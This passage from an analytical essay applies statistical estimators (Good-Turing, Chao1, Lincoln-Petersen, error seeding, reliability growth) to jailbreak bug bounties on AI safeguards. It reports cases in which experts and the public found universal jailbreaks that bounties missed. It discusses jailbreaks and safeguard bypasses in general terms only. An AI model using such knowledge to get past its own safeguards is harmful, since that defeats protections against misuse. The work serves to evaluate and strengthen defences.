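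These estimates are very rough when there are few reports. For the 37% in the example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 70%, and 19 reports may be too few for the approximation to be reliable. With two faults in common instead of four, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total would double to 48.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, tested the Good-Turing estimate on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 reports, the estimated chance of meeting a new bug averaged 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound because it is too high on average. But it was too low in 43% of these simulations, so a developer shouldn't treat a single estimate as an upper bound.

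### What happens without the duplicates

Suppose the organisers of the invented bounty keep only the first report of each fault, leaving 12 reports of 12 faults. Good-Turing then gives 12/12, a 100% chance that the next report will be of a new fault. Chao1 gives no estimate, because its formula divides by the number of faults reported exactly twice, which is now zero. A variant of Chao1 that avoids this problem gives a total of 78 faults. The hunters and the safeguard are the same as before, so the estimate rises from 20 to 78 only because the organisers discarded the duplicates.

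Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used simulations partly because public archives often contain only one report of a bug that many users have met, since reporting a bug takes effort. An archive may also cover many releases of a program, each with different bugs. The researchers recommend using automatic crash records that count how many users each bug affects.

A bounty's organisers can record duplicate reports without paying for them, which would preserve some of the information. But paying only the first finder also affects which reports arrive, because a hunter who suspects that someone else has already won may not submit. The missing duplicates can make a safeguard look as if it has more undiscovered faults than it does. The invented bounty received seven repeat reports. If hunters had withheld four of them, leaving nine faults with one report and three with two, the Good-Turing estimate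 would have been 60% instead of 37%, and the Chao1 estimate about 26 faults instead of 20.

### Unequal faults and hunters who share ideas

The derivation of Chao1 assumed that every fault is equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false for jailbreaks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts to solve 30 language-model security challenges. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, a more than 900-fold difference. The organisers chose the challenges, so faults in a real safeguard may vary less or more in how hard they are to find.

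Another invented system has ten easy faults, which hunters report three times each on average, and 30 hard ones, which they report 0.2 times each on average. Hunters should find about 15 of these 40 faults and miss 25. They should report about 6.4 faults once and 2.7 twice, so the Chao1 estimate of missed faults would be only about 7.5. The easy faults provide most of the repeats, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound on the total, although chance or problems with the data can still make it too high.

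Good-Turing works much better when some faults are harder to find than others. In the same system, it estimates an 18% chance that the next report will reveal a new fault, which is correct on average. The 25 missing faults are so hard to find that they rarely appear in the next report. But that low chance is little reassurance if one of them is severe.

Differences in difficulty also affect Lincoln-Petersen. If both groups find the same faults easy, their findings will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low. If they specialise in different kinds of attack, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. If the bounty and the expert team in the earlier example had one fault in common, the estimate would be 96 faults, even if the overlap was small because the experts had skipped whatever the bounty hunters had already tried.

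Hunters who share ideas create a similar problem. Ten people who copy a jailbreak from the same forum can submit ten reports of one discovery. Anthropic's confidentiality agreement reduces this risk, but several people may still submit the same public jailbreak. Hunters who use the same AI model to write their attacks may also arrive at the same ideas without speaking to each other. These extra duplicates make the search look more complete than it is.

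Some duplicates come from one very active person. In the data that Mulla and colleagues analysed, the most active of the 1,674 users made 37,698 attempts, about 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. Crediting each person at most once per fault would avoid counting one hunter's repeated successes as independent discoveries. But hunters would still differ in skill and persistence, so the estimate would still depend heavily on the few people who do most of the searching.

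### When are two jailbreaks the same fault?

All these methods require someone to decide which reports describe the same fault. One could group jailbreak reports by prompt, by technique, or by whether a single fix would remove the weakness they describe.

The 12 faults in the first example could be 12 techniques. Suppose no two of the 19 prompts had the same wording, and the 12 techniques exploited only five underlying weaknesses. These weaknesses had one, two, four, five and seven reports.

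| Reports count as the same fault if they share | Distinct faults | Faults with one report | Good-Turing | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | 19 | 19 | 100% | Cannot be computed |
| The technique | 12 | 7 | 37% | About 20 |
| A weakness that one fix would remove | 5 | 1 | 5% | Between 5 and 6 |

The same 19 reports can suggest that nearly all faults remain undiscovered or that nearly all have been found, depending on how broadly a duplicate is defined. A developer that wanted to look good could choose the broadest definition.

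Grouping reports by fix seems the most useful way to measure how much repair work remains. The developer could repair one weakness, replay every reported attack and count those that stopped working as one fault. But developers often repair classifiers by retraining them, which can block several unrelated attacks at once. In the extreme case, a classifier that refused every question about biology would block every biology jailbreak and make them all look like one fault. For the test to be useful, the repair would have to be narrow and leave the refusal rate on ordinary traffic about the same.

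Grouping reports by technique is more relevant to the risk from people who copy attacks. If a developer blocks one technique but another still exploits the same weakness, an attacker can switch to the second. Counting only weaknesses would hide these alternatives.

Researchers have made some progress on grouping attacks automatically. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used a language model to represent the meaning of each successful single-message attack as a list of numbers. The researchers linked attacks on different behaviours if their similarity score was above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, and the resulting clusters showed which templates people had reused. In a separate analysis, they grouped records of whole attacks, and these groups roughly matched broader strategies.

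If all variants of one common strategy counted as the same fault, that fault alone would have been enough to break every model on every behaviour in that contest. The fault count also depends on the similarity threshold. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would split some clusters and probably leave more attacks in clusters of their own, which would raise the Good-Turing estimate. Similar wording is an imperfect guide to the underlying weakness, because the same repair may stop two attacks that look completely different.

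### How often people rediscover software flaws

Security researchers have tried to measure how often two people independently find the same software flaw, mainly to help governments decide whether to keep flaws secret. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained private data on more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that use flaws the software's makers hadn't fixed. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile of such exploits. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

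*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in more than 2,600 flaws from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with two or more parties independently disclosing 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The paper also describes an earlier study by Andy Ozment, which found just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

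The two 2017 studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart followed a private collection of working exploits and checked whether someone else had made the flaws they used public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, the dataset is small and may be unusual. The researchers could not have known if a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the flaws and kept it secret, so their rate probably understates how often other people found the flaws.

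Herr and colleagues instead looked for flaws that were disclosed to developers more than once. Developers could fix a flaw after the first disclosure and stop anyone else from finding it, so a flaw that was fixed quickly may have only one report even if it was easy to find. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. The owners of a secret stockpile don't ask for fixes, so others have years to find the same flaws, but the owners may also prefer to collect flaws that are hard to find.

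Chao1 cannot give a credible estimate of the undiscovered flaws in any of these products from the 12.7% rediscovery rate. It requires a fixed set of faults, but the data combine several products over many years, during which developers kept fixing old flaws and adding new code. If one applied it anyway, assuming that about 13 of every 100 known flaws had two reports and 87 had one, it would estimate that roughly 300 more remained undiscovered.

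Herr and colleagues also had to correct their definition of a rediscovery. The first version of their paper relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of the "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or several reports from one person. For the revised version, they checked the records by hand and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties were involved. An AI developer that published its number of duplicates without making the same distinction would make independent rediscovery look more common than it is.

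Even two different finders may not be fully independent. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within a few days of each other. That could be a coincidence, or something may have drawn attention to that part of the code. Jailbreak hunters also shift their attention when someone publishes a new idea for an attack. A sudden run of duplicates may then show that everyone is searching in one place while other parts of the system get no attention.

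### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs to make other software crash. He treated each input as a caught animal, and the route it takes through the software's code as the animal's species. The number of routes that only one or two inputs have taken then indicates how many remain undiscovered.

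In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 routes, 447 of which only one input had taken. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. Any input that caused a crash would have counted as taking a new route, so the chance that the next input would cause one could be no higher than the chance of a new route. The method therefore gave a useful upper limit even though the fuzzer had not caused any crashes.

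This idea could be applied to a bounty that has found no jailbreaks by counting something more common. Hunters might, for instance, get past the input classifier in many ways but never obtain a harmful answer. If nearly all of these ways had appeared more than once, that would suggest the hunters were running out of new ones. This would limit the chance of a new jailbreak only if every new jailbreak required a new way past the classifier, which may not be true.

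The fuzzing example also shows how much Chao1 estimates can vary. Applied to Böhme's counts, Chao1 gives a total of about 6,400 routes after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, when the fuzzer appeared to have found 98% of them. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate. That error was small, but the sample was about 125 million inputs, and an estimate from a bounty with a few dozen reports is likely to have a much larger error.

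Böhme notes that his estimates cover only what that fuzzer can reach with its starting files and methods. Similarly, a bounty's duplicates can help estimate what similar hunters would find under similar rules, but not what those hunters would never look for. An estimate based only on what human participants found in GPT-5.1, for instance, could easily have missed how much more OpenAI's automated attacker would find.

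### Testers who learn as they go

Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to explore further. Their chance of finding a particular bug can therefore rise during a search, a problem researchers call adaptive bias. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. To reach a given level of safety, an engineer might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggested.

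Jailbreak hunters adapt too, by learning from refusals, building on partial successes and returning to any part of the system that looks weak. If the early reports in a bounty all described the same easy faults, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be new would be low. But one hunter may be about to turn a partial success into a completely new technique, and the duplicate counts would not show this.

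Repairs cause another problem, because one fault can hide others. A hunter who always gets past a classifier through one gap has little reason to look for a second, and some weaknesses may become visible only after the developer closes that gap. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that such hidden bugs don't invalidate their estimate, because users can reach them only by getting past the bug in front. That is true of the software as it stands, and they describe the estimate as a snapshot. But if the bug in front accounts for 30% of reports, fixing it could send up to 30% of users towards any bugs it was hiding. The developer would then need new reports on the repaired system to estimate the risk again.

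Clusters of related finds can push the estimate in the opposite direction. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which a single test reaches a new part of a program and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. Dividing the number of pieces that only one test has reached by the number of tests then gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. Across eight programs, the median error of their method was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

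The same correction would help when one hunter finds a weak area and sends several reports about it. Suppose the invented bounty's 19 reports came from ten hunters, and one of them sent five of the seven reports that nobody else matched. Two others sent one each. Dividing seven faults by ten hunters gives an expected 0.7 new faults from the next hunter. The chance that the next hunter will report any new fault is about 30%, because only three of the ten reported a fault that nobody else did. Organisers deciding whether to recruit more people would probably want both numbers.

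### What jailbreak data would allow

No published study appears to have used Good-Turing, Chao1 or Lincoln-Petersen to estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Researchers have used Good-Turing on language models for other purposes, such as studying made-up facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Work on red-teaming tends to focus on new finds. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an automated attacker by how many unique vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time and how far its attacks differ from known ones. It also measures whether an attack works again in repeated trials, which is different from whether a second searcher would find it independently.

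Records from open competitions are probably the best place to start. Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge gave prizes for the total number of successful attacks as well as for being first, so participants had a reason to submit attacks that resembled earlier ones. Researchers would still have to group the 62,000 successful attacks into faults and count each participant only once per fault. They would also have to analyse each model separately, since an attack that worked on 20 models could otherwise look like 20 independent discoveries.

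Anthropic's published campaigns provide much less data. The 13 high-risk faults in its last-generation system might support a very rough estimate if outsiders knew who found each one and which ones exploited the same weakness. The production-grade system had only one such fault, and with a single report, the Good-Turing method always gives a 100% chance that the next report will describe a new fault.

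## Which faults do bounties miss that other tests and the public find?

Duplicate reports can suggest how thoroughly a group of hunters has searched, but not which faults such hunters would never find. To learn that, we need faults that someone else found in the same system by other means. The share of those faults that the bounty also recorded estimates its probability of detecting a fault. The two-group estimate of a total uses the same arithmetic, but here we use it to judge the hunters.

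No AI developer appears to have published matched lists of this kind. The available evidence comes from a few cases in which other people broke a safeguard that bounty hunters had tested or could have tested.

### The experts who broke the two-stage cascade

Anthropic's two-stage cascade is the clearest case. Bounty participants found five high-risk faults in it, but no attack that drew answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of this system, though this took "substantial effort and automated tools".

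They write of "jailbreaks" in the plural, so the experts found at least two. If there were exactly two and the hunters found neither, the simplest estimate of the hunters' detection probability is zero, but two faults are too few to make that estimate reliable. Hunters with an independent 50% chance of finding each fault would miss both a quarter of the time, and even with a 78% chance for each, they would miss both about 5% of the time. The case is good evidence that a large bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

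The gap between the two groups may also be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how they judged the experts' jailbreaks, and their standard may have been looser than the bounty's. One of the hunters' five faults may also be the same weakness that an expert exploited more fully. Anthropic could check both possibilities by grading the experts' jailbreaks with the bounty's rubrics and comparing them with the five reports.

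Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, so the experts may have come from one of these organisations. In February 2026, a month after the paper came out, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The announcement may be unrelated to the footnote, but after it, it is less surprising that experts with automated tools could succeed where bounty hunters had failed.

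In its public summary of the paper, Anthropic says that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak of the newer, production-grade system, but it doesn't mention that experts had broken the cascade. Readers need both facts because the published evidence for the newer system is mainly 1,736 hours of the same kind of search that had missed universal jailbreaks in the older one.

### How long do expert testers need?

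UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report doesn't give the number of systems tested. The institute has studied more than 30 models, but that figure includes research on what models can do, so it is not a count of broken safeguards.

The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed only ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the first model to answer questions about biological misuse. Getting past the second model's safeguards took an expert more than seven hours, spent developing a new technique. This 40-fold increase in time is an improvement for anyone trying to stop casual misuse, but the comparison covers only two models, and much of the difference comes from whether a known weakness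 still worked.

Safeguards have also improved unevenly across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that an expert needs about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Most of the jailbreak bounties run by Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on biological or chemical questions, where the defences are strongest. Finding few faults there is weak evidence about other subjects, where an expert may need a thirtieth of the time.

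More recent tests cover cybersecurity. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from checking the final system. By the end of OpenAI's separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, the launch configuration blocked every severe cyber jailbreak verified during those campaigns. It is therefore unclear whether UK AISI's jailbreak would have worked on the model OpenAI released.

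The security company Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more about the system than an ordinary user can.

For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 12 June 2026). Bansal says in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours didn't find a universal jailbreak either.

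| System and subject | Universal jailbreak | Effort | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biology | Found, using a publicly known weakness | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| A leading model released six months later, biology | Found, using a new technique | More than 7 hours | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | Found | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | Found in every round up to launch | Hours, in some cases | Penligent |
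| Fable 5, cybersecurity | None found by 12 June 2026 | Thousands of hours, shared by several testers | Anthropic |

If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 is an important exception to UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tests. This is probably partly because Anthropic made the classifiers so strict that they block many more harmless requests than in earlier launches. FAR.AI's researchers also failed to find a universal jailbreak in the two strongest models they tested, so even specialists don't always succeed within their budget.

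Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and an updated version, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how long they spent or which attacks succeeded, so the endorsement gives no measure of the safeguards' strength.

These times are far shorter than those in bounties. Participants spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production-grade system without finding a universal jailbreak. At one every seven hours, they would have found about 250, counting repeats. The comparison is loose, because UK AISI doesn't name its two models and they may have been easier to break. UK AISI also measured how often these models complied with harmful requests, whereas Anthropic graded how detailed the answers were. Still, the difference is so large that an hour of a bounty participant's time is clearly not equivalent to an hour of a specialist's.

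### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

According to Anthropic, a safeguard bypass played a part in the suspension of Fable 5. On 12 June the company said the government's letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. By 30 June it was more definite and linked the order to the Amazon researchers' report.

It is harder to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and not the exploit demonstration that its later post described. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 puts exploit development in a high-risk category that its classifiers are meant to block, so the bypass seems to have gone beyond the safety margin. But Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so an attacker would have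 gained little from using Fable 5.

The Amazon report does not necessarily mean that the bounty or the other pre-launch tests failed. Their published result concerned universal jailbreaks, whereas the Amazon technique was narrow. Participants may have found similar bypasses that the headline result left out. Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 only when it restored the model in July, and nothing in its account suggests that the Amazon report came through a bounty.

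The fault might also have rated low on the draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards. Anthropic judged from the evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. A bounty program could therefore have recorded the jailbreak at the lowest level, unless reviewers decided to raise it, even though it led to a suspension of nearly three weeks.

That rating would also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect Log4Shell, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects it. Comparing a bounty find with a later public one would require grading both against the tools available on the same date.

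### Pliny's claims

The evidence for other supposed failures of Fable 5 is much weaker. Shortly after launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got past its safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. He also published what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak, and it had not confirmed that the prompt was authentic.

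Pliny made his claim in public posts, and Anthropic disputed it. An independent tester would have to reproduce the outputs and judge whether they were harmful before anyone could count this as an escaped fault. The leaked system prompt wouldn't count in any case under Anthropic's later rules, which exclude such leaks because the company publishes its system prompts itself.

The same caution applies to a claim attributed to Pliny in July 2026, that he had a technique that works on all major models. No developer or testing institute appears to have confirmed it publicly, and there is no public record of him submitting it to a bounty. If it worked as described, it would be a universal jailbreak of many systems, and a developer could verify it privately in an afternoon. Until someone reports such a check, the claim is an allegation and should not be counted as a fault.

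Even so, the public will probably find some faults that bounty hunters don't, because there are so many users. Suppose an ordinary user has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering a particular fault in a month. Among 100 million users, about 100 should discover it. If a bounty has 100 participants, each 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary user to succeed, it has only about a 10% chance of finding the fault that month. These numbers are invented, but the same effect applies to any product with a huge audience.

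Public finds are also a biased sample of the faults that a bounty missed. People post dramatic successes but rarely failures, and someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. A list of public jailbreaks therefore probably includes too many faults that are easy to show off and too few that are useful to criminals.

### Was it a fair comparison?

Defenders of bounties could argue, largely correctly, that the experts' success doesn't mean the bounty failed, because the experts had more time, better access or better tools. The bounty result shows what people like those Anthropic invited find under the conditions it set, and nobody promised that they would find everything. The comparison with the GPT-5.6 tests is especially unequal, because an attacker without grey-box access might need far longer than UK AISI did.

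Some faults fall outside a bounty's scope. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 covered only biology, so the cyber jailbreak UK AISI found would not have qualified, however easy it was to find. Counting it as a miss would confuse the programme's scope with its participants' ability.

The reply is weaker when someone uses the bounty's result as evidence that a safeguard is strong, as companies usually do when they report "no universal jailbreak found". For that purpose, it doesn't matter why the hunters missed a fault. The advantage in tools may also not last, because rerunning an automated attack takes much less skill than inventing it, and a criminal group might build or copy one.

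OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take substantial resources. On that view, it is no surprise when a long expert search finds one, and the resources needed matter more. Because of the gap between bounty hunters and experts, a bounty is a poor guide to the resources a well-equipped attacker would need.

Bounties also find faults that other tests miss. The 128-token error in Anthropic's 2024 bounty is the best-documented example, and the public demo of February 2025 produced a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had already tested. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests risk fitting their safeguards to a limited set of cases.

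Participants may also be able to spend longer on one line of attack than a testing team with a few weeks before a launch. The participant who found the universal attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier reported spending 100 hours on it, compared with the seven hours in UK AISI's comparison.

These examples all compare bounty hunters with a developer's own testing. No published case appears to show hunters finding a jailbreak that outside experts had looked for and missed. This may never happen, but it is at least as likely that nobody has published the comparison. Experts rarely list what they tried without success, and developers rarely say whether a bounty report was new to the experts.

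### Planting faults on purpose

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a more direct way of measuring detection in 1972. Testers add known errors to a copy of a program, give it to people who don't know where the errors are, and count how many they find. Software engineers call this error seeding. If people find planted and real faults equally easily, the number of real faults follows from a simple proportion:

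**total real faults ≈ real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found**

Suppose a developer plants ten weaknesses in a test copy of its safeguards, and hunters report six of them along with nine real faults. The estimated detection probability is 60%. If the hunters also found 60% of the real faults, there are 15 in total and six remain undiscovered.

Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. Finding six of them gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the detection probability. The estimated total number of real faults could then range from 10 to 34, and allowing for chance in how many real faults were found would widen that range.

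A larger problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A developer can plant only weaknesses it knows how to create, and these are likely to be exposed by attacks that hunters already know and will try first. The real faults that matter most are those the developer hasn't imagined. If hunters find real faults half as often as planted ones, they find 30% of them, so nine finds would imply 30 real faults, with 21 still undiscovered.

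Planted faults can also be too hard to find. A developer could make a classifier ignore anything that contains a particular random string of characters, but no hunter would guess the string. Failing to find this fault would not measure the hunters' ability to find ordinary weaknesses, and it would make the estimated number of real faults too high.

Planting faults of different difficulty and reporting the results for each level would help. If hunters found all five easy faults and one of the five hard ones, the overall rate of 60% would describe neither group. The 20% rate for the hard faults would be more relevant to a safeguard that had already survived long testing.

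Jailbreaks raise practical difficulties that Mills's programs didn't. To plant a weakness in a trained classifier, a developer might remove one family of attacks from its training data, but this could also weaken the classifier against other attacks. Hunters who find a planted weakness may also stop looking for real ones. The developer would have to pay them, since they couldn't have known the fault was planted. At $35,000 for each universal jailbreak, six finds would cost $210,000. The test copy would also give out dangerous information more readily than the real product, so only vetted participants could use it.

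Reusing old faults could solve part of the problem. Anthropic could restore a weakness that the experts used against the two-stage cascade and see whether a new group of hunters finds it. The fault would be realistic because real testing once missed it. The main risk is that some hunters might already know about it, especially if they took part in earlier rounds or someone has published a similar attack.

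No AI developer appears to have reported planting faults in a jailbreak bounty. Developers already test their automated monitors in a similar way, by showing them examples that people have judged harmful and counting how many they flag. On a deliberately difficult set, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. Nobody has published an equivalent detection rate for the people who search for the system's weaknesses.

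## Does a falling yield mean that fewer faults remain?

Another way to estimate how many faults remain uses only the discovery dates of the known ones. If a developer repairs each fault soon after someone reports it, new finds should become rarer as fewer faults remain. Software engineers have built many models on this idea, but these models work best with dozens of finds in a program that hardly changes, whereas a jailbreak bounty usually produces a few finds in a system that the developer keeps rebuilding.

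### A model in which faults run out

One of the simplest of these is the Goel-Okumoto model, which dates from 1979:

**expected finds by time t = a × (1 − e^(−bt))**

Here a is the number of faults at the start, e is about 2.718, and b measures how quickly people find any given fault. If all faults are equally easy to find, the rate of new finds is b times the number of faults left. Each repair therefore lowers that rate a little, and the curve flattens as it approaches a.

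Suppose hunters find 12 faults in the first 1,000 hours of a bounty and six in the next 1,000. The yield has halved, so the model predicts three in the third period, 1.5 in the fourth, and so on. The total comes to 24 faults, of which six remain. If hunters had found nine faults in the second period, the estimate would be 48 faults with 27 remaining. With 11, it would be 144 faults with 121 remaining. Small differences in the second count therefore change the estimate a lot, and chance alone can produce them. Even if the faults weren't running out at all, 12 or more of the 18 finds would fall in the first period about 12% of the time.

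The calculation is also valid only if the system stays the same, except that faults are repaired promptly and the repairs create no new ones. Effort must also be steady or measured. If half the hunters had left after the first 1,000 calendar hours, the yield would have halved even if faults had not become scarcer.

The model can underestimate how many faults remain when some are harder to find than others, even if every other condition holds. The section on duplicates described an invented system with ten easy faults and 30 hard ones. If we divide that search into thirds, the first third should reveal about 8.3 new faults and the second about 4.1. Because the yield halves, the model estimates a total of about 17 faults, with four remaining. But the yield fell because the easy faults were running out, and about 28 faults actually remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

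### The dispute over software flaws

Security researchers argued about this in the 2000s. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding and publishing flaws makes software safer. Publishing a flaw helps criminals attack people who haven't installed the fix. That harm is easier to justify if criminals would soon have found the same flaw themselves. But if a program has a huge number of flaws, they would probably have found a different one, and removing one makes little difference.

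He used a US government index of known flaws to study four operating systems, with between 39 and 111 flaws each. In three of them the best-fitting line sloped downwards, but none of the trends was statistically significant. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He then pooled all 1,391 flaws that he could date. Pooling biased the result towards a decline, because recent programs hadn't existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Even so, he estimated from the pooled data that half the flaws would remain after about 2.5 years.

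Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out that flaws were found at a constant rate. This does not show that the rate was constant, because a slow decline would be hard to detect in a program with 39 known flaws. He also acknowledged that the dates in the index were of poor quality.

Ozment and Schechter used better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and used its source code history to work out when each flaw first appeared. Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. Of the 86 older flaws that they split by date, 58 were reported in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. If the reporting rate had been constant, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

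They then tried seven reliability growth models, and one fitted acceptably. On that model, people were finding an older flaw every 20 days at the start of the study and every 42 days at the end. The model also implies that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by then, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. The percentage is less certain than the decline, because the other six models failed and the one that fitted, in its usual form, sets no limit on the total number of flaws. Turning its curve into a percentage therefore requires a further assumption.

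The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Half of the older flaws reported in OpenBSD took at least 2.6 years to find, close to the 2.5 years in Rescorla's most favourable estimate. The first figure covers only reported flaws and the second is meant to cover all flaws, but both describe a slow process. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, and a less careful project might improve more slowly or not at all.

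Ozment and Schechter counted old flaws separately from new ones. The total alone would have shown little improvement, even though the old code was getting safer. Reports of the older flaws fell from 55 in the first seven release periods to 32 in the last eight, while reports of flaws that developers had introduced since the start rose from 18 to 35. The total therefore fell only from 73 to 67.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. This supports the optimistic side of the dispute, at least for code that stays in place.

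None of this shows how much of the decline came from people searching less. Rescorla pointed out that his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had no record of hours or skill either. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because more people produced more fixes, or because more known flaws drew in more people.

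The number of faults found can depend heavily on how much effort people put into searching. Few flaws were known in the encryption library OpenSSL before its Heartbleed vulnerability became public in 2014, which was a sign that few people were looking. Work on the project then increased sharply, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

Organisers of jailbreak bounties can log how much people search, which is an advantage over all these studies. The number of remaining faults could fall faster than in software, because retraining a classifier can block many jailbreaks at once. If retraining creates new faults, though, those need to be counted separately from the old ones, as in the OpenBSD study.

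### What a result of zero can rule out

When hunters in a bounty find no universal jailbreaks, we have no trend to fit, but we can still calculate an upper limit on the discovery rate. If hunters find universal jailbreaks independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so a rate above 3/T would have produced at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three.

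Participants in the 2024 bounty on Anthropic's prototype worked for about 4,720 hours and found no universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the rate of finding one is about one per 1,570 hours. The number of hours is uncertain, and the ends of the 90% interval that Sharma and colleagues give would change the limit to one per 1,080 hours or one per 2,470. If the report that exploited the 128-token error counts as a find, the limit becomes about one per 1,000 hours.

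The public demo of February 2025 produced one undisputed universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that was the true rate for both systems, 4,720 hours of searching the prototype would still have found none 28% of the time. If the rates were equal and the two searches found only one jailbreak between them, it would have come from the demo 44% of the time, because the demo accounts for 44% of the combined hours. Finding one in the demo and none in the prototype is therefore little evidence that the rates differ, even before allowing for the different classifiers and questions.

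The comparison looks stronger if all four demo winners count, because if the prototype and the demo had equal rates, all four finds would fall in the demo only about 4% of the time. But if the 128-token report counts as a find for the prototype, the chance that at least four of the five finds would fall in the demo is 12%. Two of the winners also combined several jailbreaks, which would not have counted toward the prototype's headline result.

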